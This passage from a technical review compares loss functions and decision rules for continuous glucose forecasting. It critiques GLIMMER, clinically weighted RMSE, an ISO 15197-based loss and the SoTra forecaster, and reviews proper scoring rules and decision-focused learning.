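GLIMMER's main claim to novelty is that it optimises the weights instead of setting them by judgement. A genetic algorithm starts with 20 random pairs of weights between 1 and 10 and trains a network with each pair. It keeps the ten best pairs and creates ten new ones, each by averaging two of the kept pairs and adding random noise. After 25 rounds, it selects the best pair. The researchers ran this search for each patient in OhioT1DM, then averaged the selected pairs because a separate search for every new patient would take too long.

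The outcome of the search depends on the criterion for the best pair, which the GLIMMER paper describes in two ways. Its introduction describes the search as an optimisation "over the training loss", but its methods section defines the best pair as the one with the lowest RMSE on validation data. An earlier version was similarly inconsistent, defining a pair's fitness as the weighted loss in one passage and as validation RMSE in another.

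The weighted loss can't be the criterion for choosing the weights, because it would favour the smallest ones. If a network trained with weights of 5 and 5 kept the same forecasts while the weights fell to 1 and 1, its weighted loss would fall too, and retraining could only reduce it further. A search that minimised this loss would therefore move both weights towards their lower limit of 1, regardless of how the network forecast lows. The published average weights are well above 1, so the researchers probably used validation RMSE.

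RMSE treats an error on a low glucose value the same as an equal error on any other value, and most values aren't low. Choosing the weights that give the lowest RMSE therefore favours average accuracy. That may be a sensible way to tune a network, but it doesn't measure how much worse a missed low is than a false alarm. The calculation doesn't include clinical importance, although the paper describes the procedure as aligning the loss with the clinical importance of each range.

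Some of the extra weight the search put on high glucose values may have had an unrelated cause. Plain absolute error leads to a forecast of the median, while RMSE is lowest for the mean. When high values are rare but extreme, the mean is above the median, so extra weight on highs brings the forecast closer to the mean. The latest version reports that the genetic algorithm reached a lower validation error than grid search or random search. The search therefore seems to work, but RMSE is still not a clinical criterion.

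### What GLIMMER gained

The latest version reports that GLIMMER improved RMSE by up to 24.6 percent and MAE by up to 29.6 percent over baseline networks. The tests used the 12 people in OhioT1DM and 25 people from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, whose insulin pumps adjusted doses automatically. An earlier version of the paper breaks the 60-minute results down by range. On OhioT1DM, the mean absolute error changed as follows:

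| True glucose | Standard network (mg/dL) | GLIMMER (mg/dL) | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30.4 | 18.5 | 39 |
| Normal | 19.5 | 14.4 | 26 |
| High | 30.0 | 19.1 | 36 |

The main comparison changes both the loss and the inputs. Besides using the new loss, GLIMMER also receives a label for the range of each past reading and a moving average of the last 200 readings. That average covers more than 16 hours, whereas the standard network in the earlier version had only six hours of history.

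The improvement in the normal range suggests that much of GLIMMER's gain came from its extra inputs. A loss that shifts emphasis from normal values to lows and highs should make forecasts of normal values slightly worse, so it is unlikely to have cut their error by a quarter. Namazi and Shakeri later applied GLIMMER's loss to a different network without the extra inputs, and the 60-minute RMSE fell slightly in two groups of patients and rose in two others.

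GLIMMER is also worse at predicting lows than its headline figure suggests. The abstract reports 98.4 percent recall for "dysglycemic events", which combine lows and highs. In the earlier version's results for OhioT1DM, recall was 86 percent for highs but only 42 percent for lows, up from 16 percent for the standard network. Precision for lows rose from 34 to 46 percent, so GLIMMER caught more lows and a smaller share of its warnings were false. Among the Mayo Clinic patients, it caught only 13 percent of lows, up from 2 percent, and its forecasts for lows were off by 36 mg/dL on average.

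In the same tables, the combined recall is 100 percent for both GLIMMER and the standard network. A combined rate could be that far above 86 and 42 percent only if the network often mistook highs for lows or lows for highs. Those errors fall in Clarke zone E, which contained only 0.02 percent of GLIMMER's forecasts. The combined figure must therefore measure something other than the share of lows and highs that the network identified, and the 98.4 percent in the latest version may have the same problem.

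The results for lows also fit poorly with the published loss. Recall divided by precision gives the number of lows a model forecasts for each true low. For GLIMMER this is roughly 0.9 on OhioT1DM and 0.3 on the Mayo Clinic data, so it forecast fewer lows than occurred. A network that had learned to forecast a low whenever the chance of one exceeded 1 or 2 percent would forecast far more than occurred. One possible explanation is that the software applied the weights of 3.3 and 2.4 to individual errors without averaging each range separately. Another is that the network had too few lows to learn from, which is how the researchers explain its limited performance in hypoglycaemia.

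### Combining glucose range with the CG-EGA

In *A clinically weighted loss function for risk-sensitive blood glucose forecasting*, Passant and Corradini (2026) weight each error by its glucose range and CG-EGA class, and call the result clinically weighted RMSE (CW-RMSE). They trained a network called WinFormer on REPLACE-BG data to predict glucose over the next 120 minutes, once with ordinary RMSE as the loss and once with CW-RMSE. Only the loss changed, so this is a cleaner test of the loss's effect than GLIMMER's.

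| True glucose | Loss | Accurate (%) | Erroneous (%) | RMSE (mg/dL) | MAE (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | RMSE | 83.2 | 13.2 | 39.8 | 26.6 |
| Low | CW-RMSE | 88.0 | 8.1 | 29.8 | 16.4 |
| Normal | RMSE | 92.6 | 2.7 | 31.8 | 23.1 |
| Normal | CW-RMSE | 92.4 | 2.4 | 33.8 | 25.1 |
| High | RMSE | 91.2 | 4.1 | 44.9 | 30.0 |
| High | CW-RMSE | 90.6 | 4.1 | 52.3 | 34.8 |

In hypoglycaemia, erroneous predictions fell by almost 40 percent. The loss includes the CG-EGA classes, so some improvement on that score was to be expected. The lower RMSE and MAE in this range are more informative because they don't depend on the grid's borders.

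The loss of accuracy is mostly in hyperglycaemia, where RMSE rose by 16 percent, from 44.9 to 52.3 mg/dL. The CG-EGA results barely changed, with the share of erroneous predictions staying at 4.1 percent and the accurate share falling by less than a percentage point. Passant and Corradini describe performance in the normal and high ranges as maintained, which is true of the CG-EGA results but not of the size of the errors. If 3 percent of values were low and 30 percent high, the overall RMSE would rise from about 36 to 40 mg/dL.

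The trade could still be worthwhile for a device that only warns of lows, because a large drop in dangerous errors at 60 mg/dL would matter, while a few mg/dL of extra error at 250 may not. For software that calculates insulin doses, the larger errors at high glucose would be a more serious drawback.

But lowering every forecast would produce much the same pattern. Forecasts for lows tend to be too high, so lowering them reduces the error. In the normal range, forecasts err in both directions, so the changes in error partly cancel. Forecasts for highs already tend to be too low, so lowering them increases the error. The CG-EGA might not expose such a shift, because De Bois and colleagues' version can count a false warning of a low as accurate. A comparison at the same number of false alarms would show whether the new loss had made the network better at predicting when lows occur.

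The absolute accuracy figures also need caution. In De Bois and colleagues' type 1 study, the standard network made accurate predictions for 38 percent of lows at 30 minutes. WinFormer reached 83 percent before any clinical weighting, even though its figure covers forecasts up to 120 minutes ahead, which should be harder. The gap could come from differences in the patients, the selection of test cases or the way each study paired consecutive forecasts, so the change between the two losses is more meaningful than either figure by itself.

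If the software takes the square root of each batch's loss separately, CW-RMSE, like batch RMSE, gives less influence to batches with large errors. Heavily weighted errors on low glucose values make a batch's loss large, so the root cancels part of the emphasis the weights were meant to add.

### A loss built from a meter standard

*An AI-based module for interstitial glucose forecasting enabling a "Do-It-Yourself" application* (Rodriguez-Almeida, Socorro-Marrero and colleagues, 2025) takes its loss from ISO 15197, the international accuracy standard for home glucose meters. The standard requires 95 percent of readings to be within 15 mg/dL of the true value when that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15 percent of it otherwise. It also requires 99 percent of readings to fall in zones A and B of the Parkes grid.

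Their loss turns the first limit into a barrier. For a true value below 100 mg/dL, ε is simply the error. Above that, it is the error multiplied by 100 and divided by the true value, so an error of 30 at 200 mg/dL gives an ε of 15. The loss is

ε² + K × ε⁸⁰, with K = 0.1/14⁸⁰

For ε up to 14, the second term adds no more than 0.1, so the loss is practically the squared error. At 15 the loss is 250, compared with a squared error of 225. At 16 it is about 4,600 compared with 256, and at 20 it is about 250 billion compared with 400.

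A barrier makes sense if a model can keep nearly all its errors inside it, as a good meter can, but forecasting models can't. An hour ahead, even the best networks in the study had only about 56 percent of their forecasts within the limits. When some large errors are unavoidable, the 80th power makes the largest possible error outweigh everything else. For the history with a one-in-five chance of 60, the forecast that minimises the loss is about 80, almost exactly halfway between the two outcomes. It would still be about 80 if the chance of the low were one in a hundred, so the forecast would carry almost no information about the risk.

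Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues compared this loss with MSE on a year of CGM data from each of 29 people with type 1 diabetes in Gran Canaria. For each person, they trained a separate network for every combination of three designs, two losses, two horizons and four ways of splitting the year, making 1,392 networks in all. The table gives the results for the best design at each horizon.

| Horizon | Loss | RMSE (mg/dL) | Parkes zones A and B (%) | Within the 15 mg/dL or 15% limit (%) |
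|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | MSE | 21.9 | 99.77 | 79.3 |
| 30 min | ISO-based | 22.1 | 99.76 | 79.2 |
| 60 min | MSE | 38.4 | 97.79 | 56.1 |
| 60 min | ISO-based | 38.4 | 97.77 | 55.7 |

The ISO-based loss was no better even on the limit it was built from. It did help the largest network slightly at 60 minutes, and forecasts for nine people met the Parkes requirement at that horizon, compared with seven under MSE. But the differences between the losses were much smaller than the variation between people, and none of the networks met the 95 percent requirement at either horizon.

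Losses with such different best forecasts should have produced visibly different networks, so the extra term may have had little influence during training, possibly because of its scale. The researchers rescaled each person's glucose values to between 0 and 1 for the networks. Errors on that scale never exceed 1, so the extra term would be practically zero unless the software converted them back to mg/dL. K itself is about 2 × 10⁻⁹³, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that deep-learning software normally uses, so the software would round it to zero unless the code rearranged the formula.

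Both versions also used range weights. Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues divided each example's weight by how common its range was in that person's data, then doubled the result for lows and raised it by 10 percent for highs. For someone with 3 percent lows and 67 percent normal values, an example with a low would count about 45 times as much as a normal one. The weights came from each person's whole dataset rather than from each batch, which suited a batch size of one. But every network in the comparison used them, so the experiment can't show whether they helped.

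## Predicting probabilities first and applying clinical costs afterwards

A range weight mixes the probability of a glucose value with the clinical cost of missing it. With a tenfold weight on lows, the forecast in the running example is 71.4, and readers can't tell from that number whether a low is likely or just dangerous to miss. The main alternative to clinical losses handles probability and cost separately. Developers train the network to output a probability for each possible glucose value, with no clinical weighting, and then choose the forecast, alarm or dose with the lowest expected clinical cost.

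### Scores that reward honest probabilities

This approach needs a training loss that is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. A scoring rule gives a penalty S(P, y) to a stated distribution P when the outcome turns out to be y. It is proper if, whenever outcomes really follow a distribution Q,

E[S(Q, Y)] ≤ E[S(P, Y)] for every alternative P

where E is the average over outcomes Y drawn from Q. No other statement then beats the truth on average. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back to at least 1952 and recommend strictly proper rules for fitting models as well as for judging them. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the early applications were in meteorology, economics and psychology.

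Suppose the true chance of a low is p and a forecaster states q. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, counted as 1 for a low and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The expected log score, where the log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also lowest at q = p, but the expected absolute error isn't. The table gives the expected penalties when the true chance is 20 percent.

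| Stated chance of a low (%) | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under absolute error, a forecaster who believes the chance is 20 percent gets the best expected score by saying 0. Clinical weights can also make a proper score improper. If lows are weighted tenfold, a forecaster with the same belief gets the best expected log score by stating 71 percent. Gneiting proves that, in general, weighting the outcomes makes the best forecast the one for a reweighted distribution.

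Forecast probabilities can be calibrated, meaning that they match how often events occur, and still be useless. If 3 percent of readings are low, a forecaster who always gives a 3 percent chance of a low is perfectly calibrated but never warns anyone. Gneiting and Raftery therefore want forecasts to be as sharp (concentrated on few outcomes) as possible while staying calibrated.

### How SoTra is trained

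*Mitigating Exposure Bias in Risk-Aware Time Series Forecasting with Soft Tokens* (Namazi, Dolatpour Fathkouhi and Shakeri, 2025) presents SoTra, a glucose forecaster built on this principle. SoTra rescales each 24-hour glucose history by its own mean and standard deviation, then rounds every value to one of 256 levels. If the standard deviation is 50 mg/dL, neighbouring levels are about 1.2 mg/dL apart. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, reads the sequence and outputs a probability for each level at the next five-minute step.

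The loss is cross-entropy, also called the log score. It is strictly proper, and it suits mini-batch training because it has a separate term for each prediction.

A four-hour forecast takes 48 steps, and this creates a different problem. In ordinary training the network always receives the true earlier values. In use it has to continue from its own predictions, so small errors build up. SoTra's training therefore has two stages:

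1. The network learns to predict the next step from true values, which is fast.
2. It then forecasts the whole horizon from its own output, and the loss covers every step.

In the second stage, the network passes all its predicted probabilities forward instead of one chosen value. Each level has a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, and the next input is the average of these embeddings weighted by the probabilities, which is the "soft token" of the title. This average changes smoothly with the network's weights, so the gradient can pass back through all 48 steps, which it couldn't do if the software drew one value at random.

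### Choosing the forecast

Clinical costs come in after training. For each candidate forecast x, the software computes

Σ p(v) × [λ × cost(x, v) + (x − v)²]

where the sum runs over all levels v, p(v) is the predicted probability of v, and λ sets the weight of clinical risk against squared error. It outputs the candidate with the lowest total. The cost is 0 in Clarke zone A, 1 in B, 7.5 in C, 17.5 in D and 37.5 in E. Namazi and colleagues set these values after consulting diabetes experts at their institution.

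Because the software only has to compare 256 candidates, it can use costs that jump at the zone borders. Such jumps would be a serious obstacle for gradient descent. A clinic that disagreed with the costs could change them without retraining the network.

Namazi and colleagues also argue against including clinical costs in training, on the grounds that a risk-weighted loss would damage calibration and the resulting bias would grow as the network continued from its own predictions. This is plausible given how range weights affect forecasts, but they didn't train a risk-weighted version to check.

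### What SoTra gained

The glucose data came from two trials of automated insulin delivery, DCLP3 and PEDAP, the second in young children. The table gives the average zone cost ("risk") and RMSE over horizons of 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours. Among the competing models, iTransformer, a transformer that makes single-value forecasts, had the lowest risk.

| Forecaster | DCLP3 risk | DCLP3 RMSE | PEDAP risk | PEDAP RMSE |
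|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoTra | 0.58 | 32.9 | 0.79 | 37.3 |
| SoTra without clinical costs | 0.77 | 31.5 | 1.06 | 35.8 |
| SoTra without stage 2 | 1.42 | 49.9 | 2.36 | 67.5 |
| SoTra without either | 1.37 | 49.5 | 2.29 | 67.3 |
| iTransformer | 0.71 | 31.1 | 0.98 | 34.5 |

SoTra's risk was 18 percent lower than iTransformer's on average. Namazi and colleagues report that its RMSE was an average of 4.7 percent worse than the strongest baseline's, but that average includes two blood-pressure datasets. For glucose, its RMSE was about 6 percent worse on DCLP3 and 8 percent worse on PEDAP.

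SoTra's whole advantage in risk comes from applying the costs at the end. Without them, its risk is higher than iTransformer's on both datasets. The evaluation also used the same grid, with the same costs, to select SoTra's forecasts and to score them, while the other models' forecasts were made without it. A model trained on gMSE has the same advantage in a gMSE ranking. Chronos, another forecaster in the comparison, also outputs probabilities, so applying the same rule to it would have shown how much SoTra's own design contributed.

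Some separate evidence suggests that SoTra's probabilities are good. It beat Chronos by about 7 percent on both glucose datasets on the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for whole distributions. Good probabilities matter because the expected cost being minimised is calculated from them. The versions without stage 2 had much worse probabilities, and applying the clinical costs to them slightly raised the risk.

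The average risk also hides a change in the kind of error. These are the zones of SoTra's four-hour forecasts on DCLP3:

| Clarke zone | Without clinical costs (%) | With clinical costs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55.28 | 54.10 |
| B | 38.61 | 42.35 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| D | 5.68 | 2.92 |
| E | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Missed lows and highs (zone D) fell by half, but zone E errors, which point to the opposite of the right treatment, rose almost fivefold. This is probably because forecasts in the normal range carry a high penalty when a low or a high is possible, so the rule moves them out of that range, sometimes in the wrong direction.

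Under the chosen costs, this is a good trade. But if a zone E error cost more than about 108, or six times as much as a zone D error, these forecasts would have a higher total risk than the ones chosen without clinical costs. The rough penalties in the Columbia study rose tenfold with each level of severity, so a ratio of six is plausible. With a higher cost for zone E, the rule would have chosen different forecasts, which the developers could have found using the same trained network.

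### A forecast of 72 and a silent alarm

The running example, a one-in-five chance of 60 mg/dL and a four-in-five chance of 100 mg/dL, shows how the rule affects a single forecast. The zones below follow the borders in the code of the R package *Clarke and Parkes (Consensus) error grid analysis*.

| Forecast | Zone if glucose is 60 | Zone if glucose is 100 | Expected zone cost | Expected squared error |
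|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | D | A | 3.5 | 256 |
| 80 | D | A | 3.5 | 400 |
| 72 | A | B | 0.8 | 656 |
| 69 | A | B | 0.8 | 785 |

A forecast of 72 is exactly 20 percent above 60, which the code still counts as zone A, and 28 percent below 100, which falls in zone B. Compared with a forecast of 92, it lowers expected zone cost by 2.7 and raises expected squared error by 400. The rule therefore picks 72 once λ exceeds 400/2.7, or about 148. Namazi and colleagues tried values of λ from 3 to 200 and found that raising it lowered the risk and gradually increased RMSE.

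Even then, an alarm set at 70 stays silent, because the rule gives a forecast of 72, the upper border of zone A. A forecast of 69 would set off the alarm, but it has the same zone cost as 72 and a higher squared error. For true values between about 58 and 70, zone A extends above the threshold for hypoglycaemia, so a forecast can be in zone A without being low. If the possible low were 55 instead of 60, zone A would end at 70, and with λ above about 163 the forecast would be just under 70 and set off the alarm.

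The clinical costs here describe how bad it is to report one number when another is true. An alarm depends instead on how bad a missed warning is compared with a false one, and that comparison can be applied directly to the network's probabilities. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the device should warn when the probability is above one in eleven, so it would warn at 20 percent, whatever single number appears on the screen. The same probabilities also give an insulin-dosing program the unbiased mean of 92. A network trained on a clinical loss for one of these purposes would have to be corrected or retrained for the other.

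*SSMCGM-Stream* (Isaac and Patel, 2026) achieves the same separation more simply. Its network outputs three quantiles, the values that glucose should fall below 10, 50 and 90 percent of the time. The loss for the 10 percent quantile adds 0.9 for each mg/dL that the forecast is too high and 0.1 for each mg/dL that it is too low. The median is the displayed forecast, and the outer quantiles are for detecting lows and highs. In the running example, the median is 100 but the 10 percent quantile is 60, so an alarm based on that quantile would sound.

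In tests on people with type 1 diabetes, the network detected 73.5 percent of lows 30 minutes ahead while wrongly flagging 5 percent of other readings. If 3 percent of readings were low, there would be about two false warnings for each correct one. Separating the probabilities from the costs doesn't make lows easier to predict.

### When the model can't learn the whole distribution

The case for putting costs into training is strongest when the model is too limited to get all the probabilities right. Some of them will then be wrong, and a proper score doesn't account for which errors would change a decision.

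Suppose the chance of a low depends on how fast glucose is falling, and the model can only fit a straight line to that relationship. The three rates in the table are equally common. The penalty is 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, so the threshold is again one in eleven, or 9.1 percent.

| Fall (mg/dL per minute) | True chance of a low (%) | Line with the best Brier score (%) | Line chosen for its alarms (%) |
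|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| 2 | 30 | 26 | 14 |

The line with the best Brier score triggers an alarm at a fall of 1, where the true probability is too low to justify one. The other line's probabilities are much less accurate, giving 14 percent where the true value is 30, but it makes the right decision at all three rates. Its average cost is 0.53, compared with 0.68 for the first line. A nonlinear model would learn the true probabilities of 4, 5 and 30 percent and make the same correct decisions without any costs in its loss function.

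Gneiting proves that choosing the best decision for a stated distribution and scoring that decision by its cost gives a proper scoring rule. Unlike with absolute error, a model therefore can't improve its expected score by misstating its probabilities. The rule usually isn't strictly proper, though. Stated chances of 12 percent and 90 percent both set off this alarm, so they get the same penalty. This lets a limited model be wrong where its errors don't change the decision, but it also means that nobody should read its output as a probability.

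Correcting the model's calibration can sometimes make the probability-first approach work. Of the histories that the straight line gives a 13 percent risk, only 5 percent end in a low. A developer could use separate data to relabel 13 as 5, which would stop the false alarms. Relabelling can't help if the model gives the same output to histories with different risks, because the output has lost the information needed to decide when to sound the alarm.

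### Decision-focused learning

Operations researchers, who study problems such as routing and stock control, call this kind of training decision-focused learning. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) starts from the observation that more accurate predictions don't necessarily produce better decisions. Liu adds that this also affects which data are worth collecting. For a glucose alarm, extra data on the most uncertain histories might be wasted if those histories are all far from a low.

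*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) introduced the SPO loss, one of the field's standard losses. It is the true cost of the decision that a prediction leads to, minus the true cost of the best decision. Suppose one route takes 30 minutes and another takes 40. Predictions of 50 and 60 minutes are both off by 20 but still lead to the faster route, so the SPO loss is 0. Predictions of 36 and 34 minutes are each off by only 6 but lead to the slower route, so the SPO loss is 10.

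Like a count of forecasts in bad error-grid zones, this loss gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a smoother upper bound, SPO+. For the two routes, with predicted times a and b, SPO+ comes to

max(0, 10 + 2(a − b))

It is zero when the model predicts that the faster route is at least 5 minutes quicker, and it rises steadily as the predicted advantage falls below that.

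"Smart 'Predict, then Optimize'" proves that minimising SPO+ also minimises the SPO loss if the uncertain costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. A glucose alarm fails both conditions, because there are only two outcomes and their costs are very unequal. If a miss has a cost of 10 and a false alarm a cost of 1, a flexible model that minimised SPO+ would sound the alarm only when the chance of a low exceeded 50 percent, instead of 9.1 percent. A developer who used SPO+ without checking these conditions would lose the emphasis on lows that the costs were meant to add.

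When the conditions are closer to being met, the approach can work well. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's shortest-path experiments, its advantage grew as the model became less able to represent the true relationship. When that relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained on SPO+ outperformed a random forest, a much more flexible method.

### Which approach wins

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compared the approaches mathematically in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. Estimating first means fitting a distribution by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the log score, and then choosing the best decision for that distribution. Integrated training picks the model parameters whose decisions would have cost least on the training data. They measured each approach by its regret, the expected cost of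 the chosen decision minus that of the best possible one.

If the model can represent the true distribution and there is plenty of data, estimating the distribution first works better than integrated training. Its average regret is lower, and it is no more likely to exceed any given amount of regret. Maximum likelihood uses all the information in the data about the distribution, whereas integrated training learns only from differences that affect the cost. If the model can't represent the true distribution, integrated training does better, because more data only brings maximum likelihood closer to parameter values that are wrong for the decision.

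The 2023 result describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, where even a tiny flaw in the model is enough to make integrated training better. Since no real model is exactly right, applying the result directly to real datasets would always favour integrated training. Two later papers address this problem. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) analyses finite datasets and finds that estimating first can still be better when the model is nearly right, while integrated training is better when the model is clearly wrong.

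Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, measure the flaw against the noise in the data, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples:

| Model's flaw compared with noise | Better approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Estimating first | Its decisions vary less from one dataset to another |
| Similar | Depends on the problem | Estimating first varies less, but integrated training has less bias |
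| Larger | Integrated training | Its decisions are less biased |

More data can therefore change the answer, because going from 100 examples to 10,000 cuts the noise to a tenth, and a flaw too small to matter in the smaller dataset may dominate in the larger one. Lan and colleagues also show that some flaws have almost no effect on the decision, even when they are easy to see in the distribution. For example, an alarm at 70 mg/dL doesn't depend on whether the model has the right spread of values above 200.

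These theorems assume smooth costs and models with a unique best setting, so they don't cover neural networks graded on Clarke zones. They still suggest that a model as small as Kurt and colleagues' 11-parameter network may well do better if its training concentrates on the decision, and that a large transformer with thousands of hours of records is a better candidate for estimating probabilities first. But because lows are rare, the transformer's probabilities may be least reliable where they are needed for an alarm.

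For most glucose forecasters, predicting probabilities first is the better default. Clinicians disagree about the costs, and patients differ in how many false alarms they will tolerate, so it helps to be able to change the costs without training a new network. SoTra's results are compatible with this view but don't compare the two approaches. A direct comparison would train two copies of the same network, one on the log score and one on the clinical cost, and measure how many lows each catches at the same number of false alarms.

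## Testing glucose forecasters on alarms and insulin doses

Most tests of clinical losses have scored the forecasts with RMSE, an error grid or the loss's own formula. Namazi and Shakeri instead measured how useful forecasters are for warning of hypoglycaemia and choosing between insulin doses. They also trained the same network with and without GLIMMER's loss, which gives extra weight to errors on low and high glucose readings. Their study therefore comes closest so far to testing whether a clinical loss serves its purpose.

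### The trials and the alarm rule

The patient data came from four trials of automated insulin delivery, in which software adjusts an insulin pump in response to CGM readings. For each trial, the researchers trained forecasters on 70 percent of the participants, tuned them on 10 percent and tested them on the rest.

| Trial | People (test group) | Ages | Controller | Lows per day in test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
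| DCLP3 | 114 (24) | 14–71 | Control-IQ | 0.4 |
| DCLP5 | 100 (20) | 6–13 | Control-IQ | 1.0 |
| PEDAP | 99 (21) | 2–5 | Control-IQ | 1.0 |
| IOBP2 | 330 (67) | 6–79 | iLet | 0.7 |

Pumps deliver basal insulin, which is a continuous background supply, and boluses, which are single doses for a meal or a high glucose reading. Control-IQ adjusts the basal rate, suspends basal delivery when it predicts low glucose, and adds some correction boluses. Users start mealtime boluses themselves. iLet gives frequent small boluses automatically.

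A low begins with three consecutive readings below 70 mg/dL and ends with three at or above 70. An alarm sounds if any forecast for the next hour is below a cutoff, and then no other alarm can sound for at least an hour. Each alarm can match one low that starts within the following hour, and an alarm without a match counts as a false alarm. If an alarm sounds at 14:00 and a low starts at 14:20, the warning time is 20 minutes.

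In Namazi and Shakeri's main results, a low counts as caught only if the warning came at least 15 minutes before it. They tuned each model's cutoff on the validation patients to give about two false alarms a day, then left it unchanged for the test patients, where the trained models gave between 1.9 and 2.8 a day. This allowance is generous, since in DCLP3 it means about six false alarms for every real one. Some of the false alarms may have been correct predictions of lows that the controller then prevented by suspending insulin.

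In DCLP3, an alarm based on the persistence forecast gave some warning of 99 percent of lows, but it gave at least 15 minutes' warning of only 75 percent, compared with 92 percent for the best trained model. The persistence alarm can give some warning of almost every low because its cutoff can be above 70, so it sounds whenever glucose is already close to low.

### Which lows the alarms missed

The alarms did worse on lows that started within 30 minutes after a bolus. On average across eight trained forecasters and four trials, they caught 49.5 percent of these lows and 67.6 percent of the others. They caught a smaller share of the post-bolus lows in all 32 combinations of forecaster and trial, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 19 of them.

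Part of this gap may come from timing. If someone takes a bolus ten minutes before a low begins, an alarm that gives 15 minutes' notice has to sound before the bolus. The forecaster has no record of that dose yet, whatever loss it was trained on. When the required notice was only ten minutes, the gap appeared in 24 of the 32 combinations.

RMSE was a poor guide to the best alarm. In IOBP2, a network called GRU had the lowest RMSE, 24.1 mg/dL, and caught 79 percent of lows. DLinear, a much simpler linear model, had an RMSE of 26.4 mg/dL but caught 86 percent. Both gave 2.2 false alarms a day. They also had almost the same share of forecasts in the dangerous Parkes zones, so the error grid wouldn't have identified the better alarm either. Another linear model used only the latest reading, its change over five minutes and an estimate of the insulin still active. It also beat GRU in IOBP2 and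 DCLP3, but did much worse than GRU in the two trials with children.

### The same network with GLIMMER's loss

Comparing two of the forecasters isolates the effect of the loss. PatchMLP is a network that processes the glucose history in short segments. The version that Namazi and Shakeri call Glimmer\* has the same architecture and inputs but trains on GLIMMER's loss. The table gives both forecasters' results at 60 minutes, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

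| Trial | Loss | RMSE (mg/dL) | Parkes zones C–E (%) | All lows caught (%) | Lows after a bolus caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | Usual | 23.5 (22.1–24.9) | 0.60 (0.50–0.71) | 87.1 (82.9–90.9) | 73.2 (48.5–93.9) |
| DCLP3 | GLIMMER's | 22.8 (21.4–24.2) | 0.67 (0.52–0.89) | 89.7 (86.7–92.8) | 71.6 (47.4–91.8) |
| DCLP5 | Usual | 32.1 (29.6–34.9) | 2.36 (1.91–2.85) | 53.8 (48.6–59.2) | 26.5 (17.3–37.7) |
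| DCLP5 | GLIMMER's | 32.8 (30.3–35.7) | 2.74 (2.25–3.25) | 55.9 (50.1–61.5) | 30.3 (20.2–41.8) |
| PEDAP | Usual | 31.3 (28.9–33.9) | 2.34 (2.04–2.66) | 38.9 (35.9–42.0) | 22.8 (14.9–32.7) |
| PEDAP | GLIMMER's | 31.1 (28.6–33.8) | 2.04 (1.78–2.34) | 48.2 (44.9–51.5) | 22.9 (14.0–33.7) |
| IOBP2 | Usual | 25.9 (24.8–27.1) | 1.39 (1.17–1.62) | 77.9 (74.8–80.7) | 68.1 (56.3–79.6) |
| IOBP2 | GLIMMER's | 27.9 (26.8–29.2) | 1.06 (0.89–1.24) | 79.0 (76.5–81.6) | 71.7 (60.3–82.4) |

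The forecaster trained on the clinical loss caught more lows than the other version in all four trials. The two versions' false-alarm rates differed by at most 0.06 alarms a day, so the gain doesn't come from lowering every forecast and accepting more false alarms. Earlier studies of range weights couldn't rule out that explanation.

Range weights can improve an alarm even when each version of the forecaster has its own cutoff. Suppose one history always leads to 92 mg/dL, and another, from the earlier example, has a one-in-five chance of leading to 60. A network trained on squared error forecasts 92 for both, so no cutoff can separate the safe history from the risky one. With a tenfold weight on lows, the forecasts become 92 and 71.4, and a cutoff of 80 gives a warning only for the risky history.

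The gain was only 1 to 3 percentage points in three of the trials, and the intervals overlap widely. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, because the same patients tested both versions. But the intervals account only for the choice of patients, and variation between training runs could also produce differences of this size.

The exception is PEDAP, the trial with the youngest children, where the loss raised the share of lows caught from 38.9 to 48.2 percent. The share rose from 42.4 to 53.1 percent for lows that didn't follow a bolus and hardly changed for those that did. GRU caught 49.5 percent of all lows in PEDAP without GLIMMER's loss, so changing the network helped as much as changing the loss.

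The error grid was again a poor guide. In DCLP3 and DCLP5, the forecaster trained with the clinical loss caught more lows than the version trained without it, but a slightly larger share of its forecasts fell in the dangerous zones. A developer who chose between the two versions by Parkes zones would have picked the worse alarm in both trials.

### Changing the insulin plan

An alarm needs a forecast of what will happen if treatment continues as usual. Software that chooses an insulin dose needs a forecast for each possible dose, but patient records show only the result of the dose that was given. Namazi and Shakeri therefore used the UVA/Padova simulator, with 100 virtual adults on a simulated version of Control-IQ. They trained each model on ordinary simulated records, giving it past glucose and past and future insulin, but no meal data.

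For the 20 test subjects, they then ran the same episode several times with the same history and future meals but different insulin. They multiplied future basal delivery by factors from 0 to 4, or added a bolus of up to three times the subject's average. Suppose glucose after four hours is 160 mg/dL under the original plan and 120 mg/dL with twice the basal insulin, so the true effect is −40 mg/dL. A model that forecasts 150 and 170 mg/dL for the two plans predicts an effect of +20 mg/dL, which is in the wrong direction.

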